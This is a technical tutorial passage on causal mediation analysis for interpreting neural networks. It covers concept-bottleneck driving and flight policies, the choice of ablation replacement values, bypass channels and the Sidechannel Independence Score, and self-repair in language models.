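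One test of the measure used drawings of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In one training set, 99% of the horizontal bars and 1% of the vertical bars were red. Changing only the colour of each test bar showed that the true effect of colour was 0.58, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A plain comparison of the average outputs for red and green bars gave 1.00. When 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical bars in the training set were red, the true effect was zero, but the comparison still gave 0.21.

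The causal concept effect is a total effect, so it includes any effect through a bypass or through the slots of other concepts. An analyst can measure how much passes through the concept's own slot by using the edited pair of images as the treatment in the four-run procedure.

Goyal and colleagues assume that one concept can change while all the others stay the same, and they note that this may fail for mutually exclusive concepts. The assumption fails in CarRacing, a simulated driving task on which Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net. Exactly one of "straight", "left" and "right" is active for each input, so switching "left" off means switching one of the other two on. Changing "left" to "straight" and changing "left" to "right" are different treatments with different effects, so researchers have to report which one they used.

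Finally, the treatment can be the choice of policy. In *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, Herlau and Larsen (2022) study an agent that has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Their mediator is an event, such as opening the door, that can happen at any time in an episode. No single action is a sensible treatment for such an event, so they compare following one policy with following another.

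| Treatment | What stays the same | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replace the input | The policy | Why does the policy act differently in these two situations? |
| Flip a concept's label | The input and the other slots | Does this slot affect the action here? |
| Change the concept in a generated input | The rest of the scene | Does the concept's presence in the scene affect the action? |
| Switch the policy | The task | Does one policy achieve more than another by bringing about a certain event? |

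The first treatment fits most questions about a policy's concepts because it can reveal both the direct and the indirect effect. The label flip is useful for testing one slot.

### Scores, commands and chosen actions

The choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of treatment. Suppose a car scores each possible action and takes the one with the highest score. "Brake" scores 2.0 and "coast" scores 1.0. Overwriting either of two slots lowers the score for braking by 0.6, to 1.4, so the car still brakes. Overwriting both lowers it to 0.8, and the car coasts.

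If the outcome is the score, each slot has an effect of 0.6 and there is no interaction. If the outcome is the chosen action, neither slot has any effect alone and the whole effect comes from their interaction. The score is better for measuring what a slot contributes, and the chosen action is better for checking whether that contribution affected the choice.

A continuous action avoids the threshold, but the measured size of a change then depends on the units of each command. Rountree and colleagues summarize a change in several commands by its Euclidean norm, which for the aircraft is √(Δpitch² + Δroll²). In CarRacing, steering runs from −1 to 1, while throttle and brake run from 0 to 1, so going from full left to full right counts as 2 and going from no braking to full braking counts as 1. That ratio is only a software convention, but it can make a slot that mainly affects steering look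 more important than one that mainly affects braking. Reporting each command separately avoids the problem.

The measured effect also depends on whether the analyst reads the action before or after the tanh at the end of CCW-Net's head, which keeps commands between −1 and 1 by compressing large values. If a slot raises the value before tanh from 0 to 0.5, the command rises by 0.46. If it raises the value from 2 to 2.5, the command rises by only 0.02. The command is usually the right outcome because the aircraft responds to it, but a small effect may only mean that other slots had already pushed the command close to its limit.

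### From one step to a whole episode

People who use a policy often care more about the return, the total reward over an episode such as one lap of a track, than about any single action. Effects on single actions don't determine effects on the return, because each action changes the inputs that follow.

An intervention's effect on the first action can differ greatly from its effect on the state many steps later, as a hypothetical example with two cars shows. Let e be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and let each action a shift the car sideways, so that e becomes e + a. An intervention on a slot adds 0.1 to the action at every step. Without the intervention, the first car steers back towards the centre with a = −0.5e, and the second does not correct its position at all. Both cars start at the centre, and the intervention changes the first action of each by 0.1. After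 100 steps, the first car has settled 0.2 metres off centre, where its corrections cancel the added 0.1, while the second is 10 metres off centre and has left the road.

Errors in real policies can also matter less than their size suggests. On CarRacing, CCW-Net imitated the original policy's actions with a mean squared error of 0.0419, about 28 times the earlier CW-Net's 0.0015. Rountree and colleagues watched both policies drive, and both completed the task. If the rest of the policy had not corrected for them, even much smaller errors could have accumulated until the car left the track.

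Using the return as the outcome also means that a bottleneck no longer guarantees a direct effect of zero. Suppose an analyst records all slot values while a car drives along a straight road, then writes them into the policy step by step on a road that bends. The car repeats the recorded commands exactly, so the direct effect of the road on the commands is zero. But those commands now take the car off the road at the bend. The direct effect on the return is large because the shape of the road affects the return through the world outside the network.

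To measure an effect on the return, the analyst needs a simulator that can restart from the same state with the same random numbers, and must decide how long the intervention lasts. Overwriting "left" for one step tests the effect of a brief error, while overwriting it for a whole lap tests a policy that never has the concept. After the first altered step, the other slots respond to new inputs, so an effect that begins at one slot may reach the return through all of them.

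Herlau and Larsen measure mediation over whole episodes from the start. Policy a tries to reach the goal. Policy b first tries to bring about the event Z and then continues as policy a. With the return as Y, the natural indirect effect is

NIE = (E[Y | Z = 1, a] − E[Y | Z = 0, a]) × (P(Z = 1 | b) − P(Z = 1 | a)).

The first factor is how much better policy a does in episodes where the event happens, and the second is how much more often the event happens under policy b. Their method learns a definition of Z that makes the product large, and the learned event closely matched the opening of the door. Policy a had an average return of 0.41 in episodes with the event and 0 in episodes without it. Its overall return was 0.24, so the event happened in about 59% of its episodes. Under policy b it happened in 79%, so the indirect effect was about 0.41 × 0.20, or 0.08. The measured total effect, a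 rise in return from 0.24 to 0.30, was less than twice its standard error.

The formula relies on an assumption that the four runs on a network do not need, because it compares episodes in which the door happened to open with episodes in which it did not. An easy maze could make both the door and the goal easier to reach, and the formula would then count some of the maze's effect as the door's.

### What to write into a slot

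An intervention on a slot needs a replacement value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways replacing a value can change the output. Deletion removes the information the old value carried about the input. Spoofing adds false information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or respond in a way that no real input produces.

A hypothetical car shows how much the replacement value matters. Its slot has the value m = 5 on a clear road and m = 8 in front of an obstacle. Its braking force is Y = 3(m − 5), which is normally 0 on a clear road and 9 in front of an obstacle. The table shows the braking force in front of an obstacle when the analyst overwrites the slot.

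| Replacement | Slot value | Braking | Drop in braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | −15 | 24 |
| Mean, with obstacles in half of the data | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Value from a clear road | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Draw from a generative model | 5.2 | 0.6 | 8.4 |

The actual difference between the two roads is 9. A replacement value of zero makes the car accelerate hard, which it never does in normal driving, and the effect looks almost three times as large.

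**Zero** needs no data and is the same for every case, so it is easy to reproduce. But as Mueller and colleagues point out, it has no inherent meaning inside a network, where a unit's ordinary value may be far from zero. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), zero is typically an unusual value unless training included switching off whole layers at random. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, also treats zero as arbitrary and repeats its main experiments with mean values. Zero has a clear meaning in some policies, for example when a slot holds the probability that a concept is present.

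Li and Janson measured how much spoofing contributes. They used GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For each attention head and each feedforward block, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least damage to the model's predictions. No replacement that is independent of the input can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average of the damage from constants. Any damage beyond this minimum must therefore come from spoofing. For the median component, the minimum was 11.1% of the damage from replacing its output with zero, 33.0% of the damage from using the mean and 17.7% of the damage from using a value from a random other input, so most of the damage under these common methods came from spoofing.

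Replacing a component with the least damaging constant shows how well a model could do without it. This replacement is less suitable for mediation analysis, which estimates what the slot would have contributed under another treatment, because the constant need not be a value that the slot takes under any treatment.

**The mean** is usually closer to ordinary values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) describes another advantage, which is that using the mean removes information that varies across the chosen data and keeps what is constant. The choice of data is therefore part of the definition of the effect. If only 10% of the invented car's data contained obstacles, the mean would be 5.3 instead of 6.5, and the drop in braking would be 8.1 instead of 4.5.

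A mean can also be a value that never occurs. In CCW-Net, two active slot vectors of length 0.9 that point in opposite directions have a mean of length 0, which represents an absent concept. Replacing a value with its mean can also do more damage than replacing it with zero. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports that in image classifiers trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, setting feature maps to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. Some units in such networks may be at zero for many inputs, which would make zero a more typical value than the mean.

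**A value from another real input** has occurred in that slot before. If the analyst draws many such values and averages the outcomes, the result can differ from that of a single run with the mean value. Suppose the action is m², where m is the value in the slot and is equally often −1 and 1. Writing in the mean gives an action of 0, while writing in either real value gives 1. *The Hydra Effect* describes this as the difference between averaging the activations and averaging their effects.

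The source of the replacement value also matters, because the slot may hold traces of other details of the input, such as weather, speed and traffic. A random input may differ in all of these. A counterpart that differs only in the treatment keeps them the same, and it supplies the value that a natural effect requires. Interventional effects instead use random draws from the slot's distribution. Rountree and colleagues' evaluation uses draws from similar real inputs, a compromise between the two approaches.

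**A draw from a generative model** can supply a counterpart that nobody has recorded. Goyal and colleagues generate counterpart input images with a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder turns a code and a set of labels into an image. Their first estimator generates two images from the same random code, one with the concept and one without, and compares the classifier's outputs. The second encodes a real image, generates a counterpart with the concept flipped, and compares the classifier's outputs on the real and generated images.

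For the heavily biased bars, where the true effect was 0.58, the first estimate was 0.59 and the second was 0.30. The second estimate was also about half the true value on photographs with pasted objects (0.345 against 0.694). On coloured digits, both estimates were close to the true value. One possible reason for the errors is that any flaw in the generated image affects only one side of the second comparison.

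Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generative model. The first takes the class itself as the concept, which should have a strong effect. On the coloured digits, its effect was 0.152 out of a maximum of 0.2. The second uses a dummy concept assigned at random, which should have no effect, and its effect was 0.003. A model that fails either check is probably unreliable, but passing both does not prove it correct, because the generator can still add cars whenever it is used to add bicycles.

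### Activations the network never meets

A value that occurs naturally in one slot can still be unnatural in combination with the values in the other slots. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the natural values of two units fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. If one tries enough pairs, the same happens for almost any shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes, where each unit has the same range whatever the other unit's value.

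Slots for mutually exclusive concepts do not take every combination of values. The lengths of the "climb" and "dive" slots are close to (1, 0) when the aircraft climbs and close to (0, 1) when it dives. If an analyst copies the "climb" slot from a climbing aircraft into a diving one, the lengths become close to (1, 1), and the head has to compute an action for an aircraft that is climbing and diving at once. That combination never occurred in the head's training on the task, so its response is weak evidence about normal flight. Changing both slots together avoids this problem.

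Grant and colleagues also constructed a small network in which such an activation gives a misleading result. Its score is the sum of three units, and a positive score means class A. The two natural activations for class A have scores of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two for class B have scores of 0. A common method adds the difference between the two class means to a class B activation. This raises the score of the first class B activation to 0.5, so the researcher seems to have found how the network represents class A. But the entire 0.5 comes from the third unit, which is inactive in every natural activation of either class, so the intervention changes the decision through a path that the network never uses.

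As a safeguard, they suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. In the example, this removes the change of decision, which they take as confirmation that the unnatural activation caused the change. However, the nearest mixture is the mean of the two class A activations, and their weights give that mean a score of 0. Even a correct intervention would have failed this test, because a point between two natural activations can be unnatural. The example therefore also shows that replacing an activation with its class mean can change the decision.

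The effects of an unnatural activation may stay hidden until the context changes, so a test in only one context can miss them. In an extension of the same network, an altered activation still leads to class A when a context value is below 0.75, but leads to a third class when that value is above 0.75. Without the intervention, no context value below 1 could produce the third class.

Interventions often produce unnatural activations. Grant and colleagues examined three widely used intervention methods on language models, and all three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other. They stress that this does not make the published results wrong, since a change that has no effect on any later layer cannot invalidate a claim about the output. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions move activations in directions that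 affect later layers, and repeat the interventions in different contexts.

They also trained interventions to stay closer to natural activations. On a synthetic task, this reduced a measure of the distance between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the interventions still had the intended result more than 99% of the time. A smaller distance lowers the risk of activating an unused path but does not eliminate it. For a policy, a simpler check is to compare each altered set of slots with its nearest natural set and look for units in the head that become active only during interventions.

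### A zeroed slot in CCW-Net

Rountree and colleagues designed CCW-Net so that a slot of zeros contributes exactly zero to the head's weighted sum, whatever the slot's weight, because none of the matrices in the sum has an added constant. Training also pushes the slots of inactive concepts towards zero, so zero is a fairly ordinary value for them.

Zeroing a slot still differs from deleting it. A slot's weight is proportional to e^s, where s is its match with the output, also known as its logit. A slot of zeros has a logit of 0, and e⁰ is 1, so the slot keeps a positive weight. Suppose there are two slots, both with a logit of 1:

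- Before the intervention, each slot has a weight of e/(e + e) = 0.50.
- After the analyst zeroes the second slot, the first has a weight of e/(e + 1) = 0.73, and the second keeps 0.27.
- If the analyst deleted the second slot, the first would have a weight of 1.

The change in weights affects the result. Suppose the first slot has the value 2 and the second has the value 4, so that the weighted sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. Subtracting the second slot's contribution of 2 would leave 1. Zeroing the slot raises the first slot's weight to 0.73 and leaves 0.73 × 2 = 1.46, while deleting it raises that weight to 1 and leaves 2. The measured effect of zeroing is therefore 3 − 1.46 = 1.54, which is less than the 2 the slot contributed because the first slot's contribution grew by 0.46.

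The proposition that Rountree and colleagues prove covers any number of slots. If an intervention changes only slot j, it multiplies the weights of all other slots by the same factor,

γ = (S + e^(s_j)) / (S + e^(s′_j)),

where S is the sum of e^s over the other slots, s_j is the old logit and s′_j is the new one. In the example, γ is 2e/(e + 1), or 1.46. If the old logit is negative, zeroing the slot raises its weight and lowers all the others. With logits of 1 and −1, the first slot's weight falls from 0.88 to 0.73 when the analyst zeroes the second.

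The reference point with all four slots at zero comes from the architecture. It does not occur in the data, because the aircraft always has two active concepts in flight. Effects measured from that point are well defined, but they describe a state that the aircraft policy never enters on its own.

### Drawing a slot value for the flipped label

Zero can represent an absent concept, but representing a present one requires a plausible active value. To examine what would happen if "climb" were active during a dive, Rountree and colleagues draw a value for the "climb" slot from a normalizing flow, a reversible function that turns random noise into samples resembling its training data.

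CCW-Net has one flow per concept. For slots with several numbers, each flow consists of eight coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves one part of the vector, u, unchanged and uses it to rescale and shift the other part, v:

v′ = v × exp(a(u, k)) + b(u, k)

Small neural networks compute a and b. The context k consists of the input, the labels of the concept's mutually exclusive set and a learned code for the concept. Since u is unchanged, one can recompute a and b and solve for v. Because the flow is reversible in this way, one can calculate the probability it assigns to any slot value. Training maximizes the probability of the encoder's actual slot values.

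For an aircraft in a dive, a draw for "climb" works as follows:

1. Flip the labels of the vertical set, so that "climb" is active and "dive" is inactive.
2. Draw random noise and pass it through the "climb" flow, with the flipped labels and the original input as context.
3. Write the result into the "climb" slot and leave the other three slots as they were.
4. Run the head and subtract the original action from the new one.

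If the "climb" slot has no influence while its concept is inactive, the difference is zero, and one of CCW-Net's training losses pushes the difference toward zero. But the third step leaves the "dive" slot active, so the head again receives values for an aircraft that climbs and dives at once. The test is useful for showing that the slot has no influence under this odd combination of values, but it doesn't show how the policy would behave in a real climb.

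The draw is also an extrapolation. Rountree and colleagues list positivity as a condition, which means that a range of slot values must be possible for every input. In a deterministic network, each input produces exactly one value per slot, and the data normally pair each input with one label. The data therefore contain no example of an active "climb" slot for this diving aircraft, so the flow has to generalize from climbing aircraft in similar situations, and the draw is a guess if there are none.

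The flow is more limited for slots that hold a single number, as in the CarRacing version. One number can't be split into two parts, so Rountree and colleagues use eight steps that each rescale and shift it according to the context. Eight such steps in a row are equivalent to one, so for a given input and label, the flow can only rescale and shift the noise distribution. It cannot represent a slot whose values form two separate clusters. A flow can also produce a vector longer than 1, which the encoder never does, so an analyst should compare the lengths of the draws with those of real slots.

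The reported percentages for the aircraft and CarRacing do not depend on the flow, because Rountree and colleagues calculate them from real slot values.

### Choices to report

The example in the table concerns an effect of the "climb" and "dive" slots in the aircraft policy.

| Choice | What to state | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment | Both values and what stays fixed | A diving input replaced by a similar climbing one |
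| Outcome | Where it is measured, and in what units | Pitch command after tanh |
| Duration | Length of the intervention and of the measurement | One step for both |
| Replacement value | Source, and the data or model behind it | Both slots taken from the diving input |
| Other slots | Their values during the intervention | Left at their values for the climbing input |
| Naturalness | Distance from natural activations, and contexts tested | Distance to the nearest real set of slots, at several speeds |

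## Measuring the direct effect when a path bypasses the concepts

A bottleneck makes the direct effect zero, but it also limits the network to what the concepts can express. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta et al., 2025) measured the resulting loss of accuracy on small photographs of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes. The eight concepts were broad categories such as "tops", which covers T-shirts, pullovers and shirts, so even a classifier that received the true concept labels reached only 60% accuracy. The paper's network reached 57.1% from the concepts alone. With a bypass it reached 92.4%, close to the 92.7% of a network without concepts.

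Concept sets for driving or flying are incomplete in the same way. For a car, "obstacle" does not include the distance to the obstacle, and for an aircraft, "climb" does not specify how steeply to climb. Designers can add more concepts, but someone has to label them, so many designers add a bypass instead.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that six published designs with a bypass share the structure Y = h(C, Z), where C is the values of the concept slots and Z is whatever the bypass carries. The network computes both from the input. In some designs Z is a vector of unlabelled numbers, and in one it is a single correction added to the output. In another, Z selects which of several learned logic rules the network applies to the concepts.

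### Holding one part and changing the other

Suppose a car has the concept "obstacle" (C = 1 if there is one) and a bypass that registers whether the obstacle is near (Z = 1) or not (Z = 0). Its braking force is h(C, Z) = C(3 + 6Z):

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C = 1 | 3 | 9 |

The four-run procedure from the first toy car also works here. We measure the direct effect by holding C at its value for one of the two inputs and switching Z, and the indirect effect by holding Z and switching C. Each effect has two versions, depending on which input the fixed value comes from.

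When a clear road changes to one with a near obstacle, C and Z both go from 0 to 1 and braking rises by 9. The direct effect is 0 with C at its old value and 6 with C at its new value. The indirect effect is 3 with Z at its old value and 9 with Z at its new value. An analyst who reported only the direct effect at the old value of C would wrongly conclude that the bypass does nothing. Without the bypass, the car would brake with a third of the necessary force.

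The result also depends on which two inputs are compared. Changing the input from a distant obstacle to a near one leaves C at 1, so the entire increase of 6 is direct. Such pairs are common when the concept set is incomplete, because many inputs for which the policy should act differently have the same concept values.

Running the policy on the first input with Z replaced by its value from the second input should give the same action as running it on the second input with C held at its value from the first. If the two actions differ, some path to the action bypasses both C and Z.

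When a person corrects a concept in the network of Kalampalikis and colleagues, C also changes while Z stays fixed at the value the network computed from the input. How much the correction helps therefore depends on how much of the output Z determines.

### The Sidechannel Independence Score

Debot and Marra propose a single number for how often a network's decisions depend on its bypass, which they call a sidechannel. They run the network in two modes:

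- Default mode: p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)
- Bottleneck mode: p(ȳ | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z) · p(y | c, z)

Both sums run over all values of c and z. They differ only in that bottleneck mode replaces p(z | x) with p(z), which does not depend on the input. p(z) can be the average of p(z | x) over the training data, or an extra set of learned parameters.

The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs on which the two modes lead to the same decision:

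SIS = E[1(y_x = ȳ_x)]

Here y_x and ȳ_x are the decisions in default and bottleneck mode, and 1(·) equals 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. A score of 100% means that removing the input's own Z never changes a decision. Since both modes use the same concepts, every mismatch comes from the bypass. The score therefore measures the direct effect, but it compares each input's Z with a typical value rather than with the Z of a second input, so it is closer to an interventional effect than to a natural one.

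The score comes from a finite test set, so it needs a margin of error. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution as long as the inputs are independent draws:

P(|estimated SIS − true SIS| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With n = 1,000 inputs, ε is 0.043, so an estimate of 60% has an interval from 55.7% to 64.3%. Debot and Marra state 58% to 62% for this example, which is too narrow, because a margin of 2 points requires about 4,600 inputs. Consecutive frames from one drive are not independent, so a policy's test set needs inputs from many separate episodes.

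### What a count of decisions misses

The score counts changed decisions, so it misses changes in the size of an action. Suppose half of the car's inputs show a near obstacle, a quarter show a distant one and a quarter show a clear road, so the average of Z is 0.5. With this value in the bypass, the car brakes at 6 for every obstacle, although it should brake at 9 for near ones and 3 for distant ones. If the decision is "brake or don't brake", both modes always agree and the score is 100%.

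Applying the score to the exact braking force would cause the opposite problem, because any difference at all would count as a mismatch. A better measure for a continuous action is the average size of the difference between the two modes. It is 2.25 for this car, in the same units as the braking force.

A high overall agreement score can also hide the bypass's effect on rare decisions. Suppose a car has to brake in 5% of frames and relies entirely on its bypass to do so. In bottleneck mode it never brakes, but the two modes still agree on 95% of frames. Computing the score separately for each decision reveals the problem, because agreement on braking frames is 0%.

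### How much trained networks use their bypass

Debot and Marra tested five designs on two tasks. The first was to predict attributes such as "young" in about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, using facial attributes such as "blond hair" as concepts. These concepts do not determine the outputs. The second was to add two handwritten digits, using the digits themselves as concepts, which determine the sum.

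Networks that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on the addition task with designs flexible enough to compute the sum from the digits. Those networks could have computed the sum without the bypass, but nothing in their training discouraged its use.

Some designs need the bypass even when the concepts are complete. Suppose the correct output is 1 if exactly one of two concepts is present. No linear function of the two concepts can compute this, so a network with a linear final layer has to compute "first but not second" and "second but not first" elsewhere and send them through the bypass. On the addition task, designs with this limitation were either accurate but fully dependent on the bypass, or independent of it but very inaccurate. A large direct effect can therefore mean that the concepts are missing information, that the part of the network after them is too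 simple, or that the network learned to use the bypass without needing it.

To discourage unnecessary use, Debot and Marra turn the comparison between the modes into a training penalty. Counting matches does not give a usable gradient, so they penalize the distance D between the output probabilities of the two modes. Training then maximizes

log p(y | c, x) + α · log p(c | x) − β · D(default, bottleneck),

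summed over the training examples. The first term rewards correct outputs and the second rewards correct concepts. The weight β sets how strongly training discourages use of the bypass, and they tried 13 values from 0 to 5.

With the penalty, flexible designs solved the addition task accurately without relying on the bypass. On the photographs, the most accurate network with a linear final layer reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights for the output "young" belonged to unlabelled numbers from the bypass, while with it the large weights belonged to concepts such as "gray hair". Correcting concepts by hand also improved the output more in networks trained with the penalty.

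The scores with and without the penalty are not fully comparable, however. Networks trained with the penalty learned their own replacement for Z and used it throughout training. For networks trained without it, Debot and Marra replaced Z with the average of all the Z vectors, a value these networks may never have processed. Some of their mismatches may be caused by this unusual value, and these would overstate how much the networks normally depend on the bypass. Replacing Z with Z vectors from real inputs would test this.

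Kalampalikis and colleagues discourage the network from using the bypass by switching it off at random during training. Debot and Marra found that this technique raised the score only as far as it could without lowering accuracy. Kalampalikis and colleagues report that their network stayed highly accurate on the clothing photographs even when the bypass was off in almost every training step. However, a bypass that is rarely available during training can still determine many outputs afterwards.

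Their own measure, Concept Channel Importance, is the concepts' share of the network's predictive success. It averages the improvement from adding the concepts first and the improvement from adding them after the bypass. Suppose accuracy is 10% with neither the concepts nor the bypass, 60% with the concepts alone, 90% with the bypass alone and 92% with both. The concepts add 50 points if they come first and 2 if they come second, an average of 26. The bypass adds 80 or 32, an average of 56. The concepts' share is therefore 26/82, or 32%, which is below the 50% that Kalampalikis and colleagues recommend as a minimum. They measure success with a statistical loss instead of accuracy, but the arithmetic is the same. Unlike the Sidechannel Independence Score, which requires only the network's own outputs, this measure requires the correct answer for every input.

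### When the two effects add up

Most networks have no concept layer, so researchers use ordinary components as mediators. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every component has a bypass. Each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, and everything already in the sum continues past the layer.

The near-additive result that Vig and colleagues obtained in 2020 is surprising because a bypass usually interacts with the component. The result depends on each attention head having the same effect under the old input as under the new one, so they compared the two effects for each head and sentence. A straight line fitted to these pairs had a slope of 1.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and accounted for 78% of the variance. The condition held well on average, but not for every head and sentence.

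Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, explain why. The interaction is limited by the product of three quantities: how far changing the input moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how curved the rest of the network is between the two. Vig and colleagues changed only one pronoun, from "she" to "he", so the first two quantities were small.

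The first toy car, Y = 2x + 3m + 4xm, behaves the same way. When x and m both go from 0 to 1, the interaction accounts for 4 of the total effect of 9, or 44%. When both go only from 0 to 0.1, it accounts for 0.04 of 0.54, or 7%. The direct and indirect effects therefore almost add up to the total effect when the inputs are nearly identical, but they may not for larger changes.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked all attention heads by both versions of the indirect effect, with the interaction (7 for the toy car) and without it (3). For a task with nearly identical sentences, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 Small. For the gender-bias task, the correlation was 0.60. For a task with larger differences between the sentences, it was 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. The choice of version can therefore change which heads seem to matter most.

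### When later layers compensate

A bypass can also respond to the intervention. *The Hydra Effect* reports experiments on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. The researchers replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each layer contributed to the score of the word the model had originally preferred.

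When a layer was switched off, later layers made up for part of the loss, an effect researchers call self-repair. In some cases another attention layer contributed more. In others, late layers that normally lower the preferred word's score lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Training cannot have caused self-repair by switching off parts at random, because this model's training never did so.

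Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several model families and found self-repair on ordinary text. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss of the head, so removing the head improved the prediction.

They attribute perhaps 30% of the effect to normalization, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves everything else larger. Suppose a word has a score of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the rescaled remainder 2% larger. The remaining 14.5 then becomes 14.79, so the score falls by only 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component has responded. CCW-Net's attention weights can have a similar effect, since zeroing one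 slot changes the weights of the others.

Compensation also occurs outside language models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports it in an image model, where it depended on what the removed block had computed as well as on the size of the disturbance. Policies that process camera images may therefore compensate too.

### Two meanings of "direct effect"

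In the work on self-repair, the "direct effect" is the part of a component's effect on the output that does not pass through later components. This differs from the direct effect of an input, which is the part that does not pass through the concept slots. A small example shows how far apart the two can be. A car's braking is Y = m + r, where m is a concept slot and r is a later component:

- m = 5x
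- r = 3.5x − 0.7m

On a clear road (x = 0), m, r and the braking force are all 0. In front of an obstacle (x = 1), m is 5 and r is 3.5 − 3.5 = 0, so the car brakes with a force of 5, all of which seems to come from the slot. If the analyst sets the slot to 0 with the obstacle still there, r rises to 3.5 and the braking force falls only to 3.5.

| | Effects of the input | Effects of the component m |
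| --- | --- | --- |
| What changes | Clear road to obstacle | Slot value from 0 to 5, with an obstacle present |
| Mediator | The slot m | The later component r |
| Total effect | 5 | 1.5 |
| Direct effect | 3.5, around the slot | 5, straight to the output |
| Indirect effect | 1.5, through the slot | −3.5, through r |

The component's total effect of 1.5 is the same quantity as the input's indirect effect. The component's direct effect of 5 does not appear in the first column. In a paper on self-repair, a "direct effect of 5" would be an effect that goes through the slot, not one that avoids it.

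The input's direct effect of 3.5 correctly predicts how hard the car would brake if the slot failed. It does not mean that r usually supplies 70% of the braking force, because r contributes nothing in either normal run. An analyst can distinguish r's compensation from its usual contribution by overwriting the slot twice, once with r free to respond and once with r frozen at its stored value. The braking falls by 1.5 in the first run and by 5 in the second, and the difference of 3.5 is the compensation.

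### Backups and counterweights

The later component in this example always adds 3.5 for the obstacle and subtracts 0.7 for each unit of the slot, rather than switching on when the slot fails. In normal driving the two terms cancel out. A different car might have a true backup, which stays at 0 until the slot falls close to zero and then supplies 3.5. Setting the slot to 0 gives the same result in both cars, but setting it halfway, to 2.5, distinguishes them because r rises to 1.75 in the first car and stays at 0 in the second.

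Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, used such intermediate values on four language models that judged statements as true or false. They found the one or two neurons that carried about half of the effect on the answer. They then moved these neurons step by step from their normal values to their values for the opposite statement and measured how 81 later units responded.

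For 68 of the 81 units, the response followed a sloping straight line, opposing the main neurons in 52 units and reinforcing them in 16. Lines fitted to three settings predicted the response at settings in between with a typical error of 9% of the unit's range. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that what looks like repair is a fixed opposition that is always present, and that removing a component only releases it. They disagree with Rushing and Nanda, who thought a single explanation unlikely. The evidence covers only one kind of task and units selected for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsehood. The lines also stop predicting the response once the main neurons move far outside their normal range.

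*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the compensating components as dormant backups. In the small version of GPT-2, three attention heads help the model complete a sentence with the right name. Removing all three lowered the model's preference for that name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

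Gong and colleagues search for backups by comparing a head's effect before and after removing the main heads. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this method identified the eight backups with a score of 0.94, while the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. They also prove that a perfectly dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component while the main components are in place.

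The two accounts may describe some of the same components. In the toy car, r looks dormant because it contributes nothing in normal driving, but it is also a counterweight with a constant slope. Ahmad and colleagues tested ten heads in the same GPT-2 task and found that the responses of seven followed a straight line, with all seven opposing the main heads. Under either account, overwriting a single slot can make it seem less important than it is. An analyst who suspects this should try several replacement values and remove suspected backups along with the slot.

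### Interventions on game-playing policies

Networks that play games usually have no concept slots either, so researchers must find where a network represents a concept before they can change it. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner and colleagues did this with the policy network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. This network keeps a separate vector for each square of the board. The researchers ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position, then copied one square's vector from the altered position into the run on the puzzle.

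Certain squares involved in the best future moves were unusually important for the network's choice of its first move. This experiment holds the input at the original puzzle, so it measures the version of the natural indirect effect that gives 7 for the first toy car. The researchers also trained a probe to read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal values. It was 92% accurate in positions where the network found a single best line. This accuracy shows that the information is present, but it doesn't measure any kind of effect.

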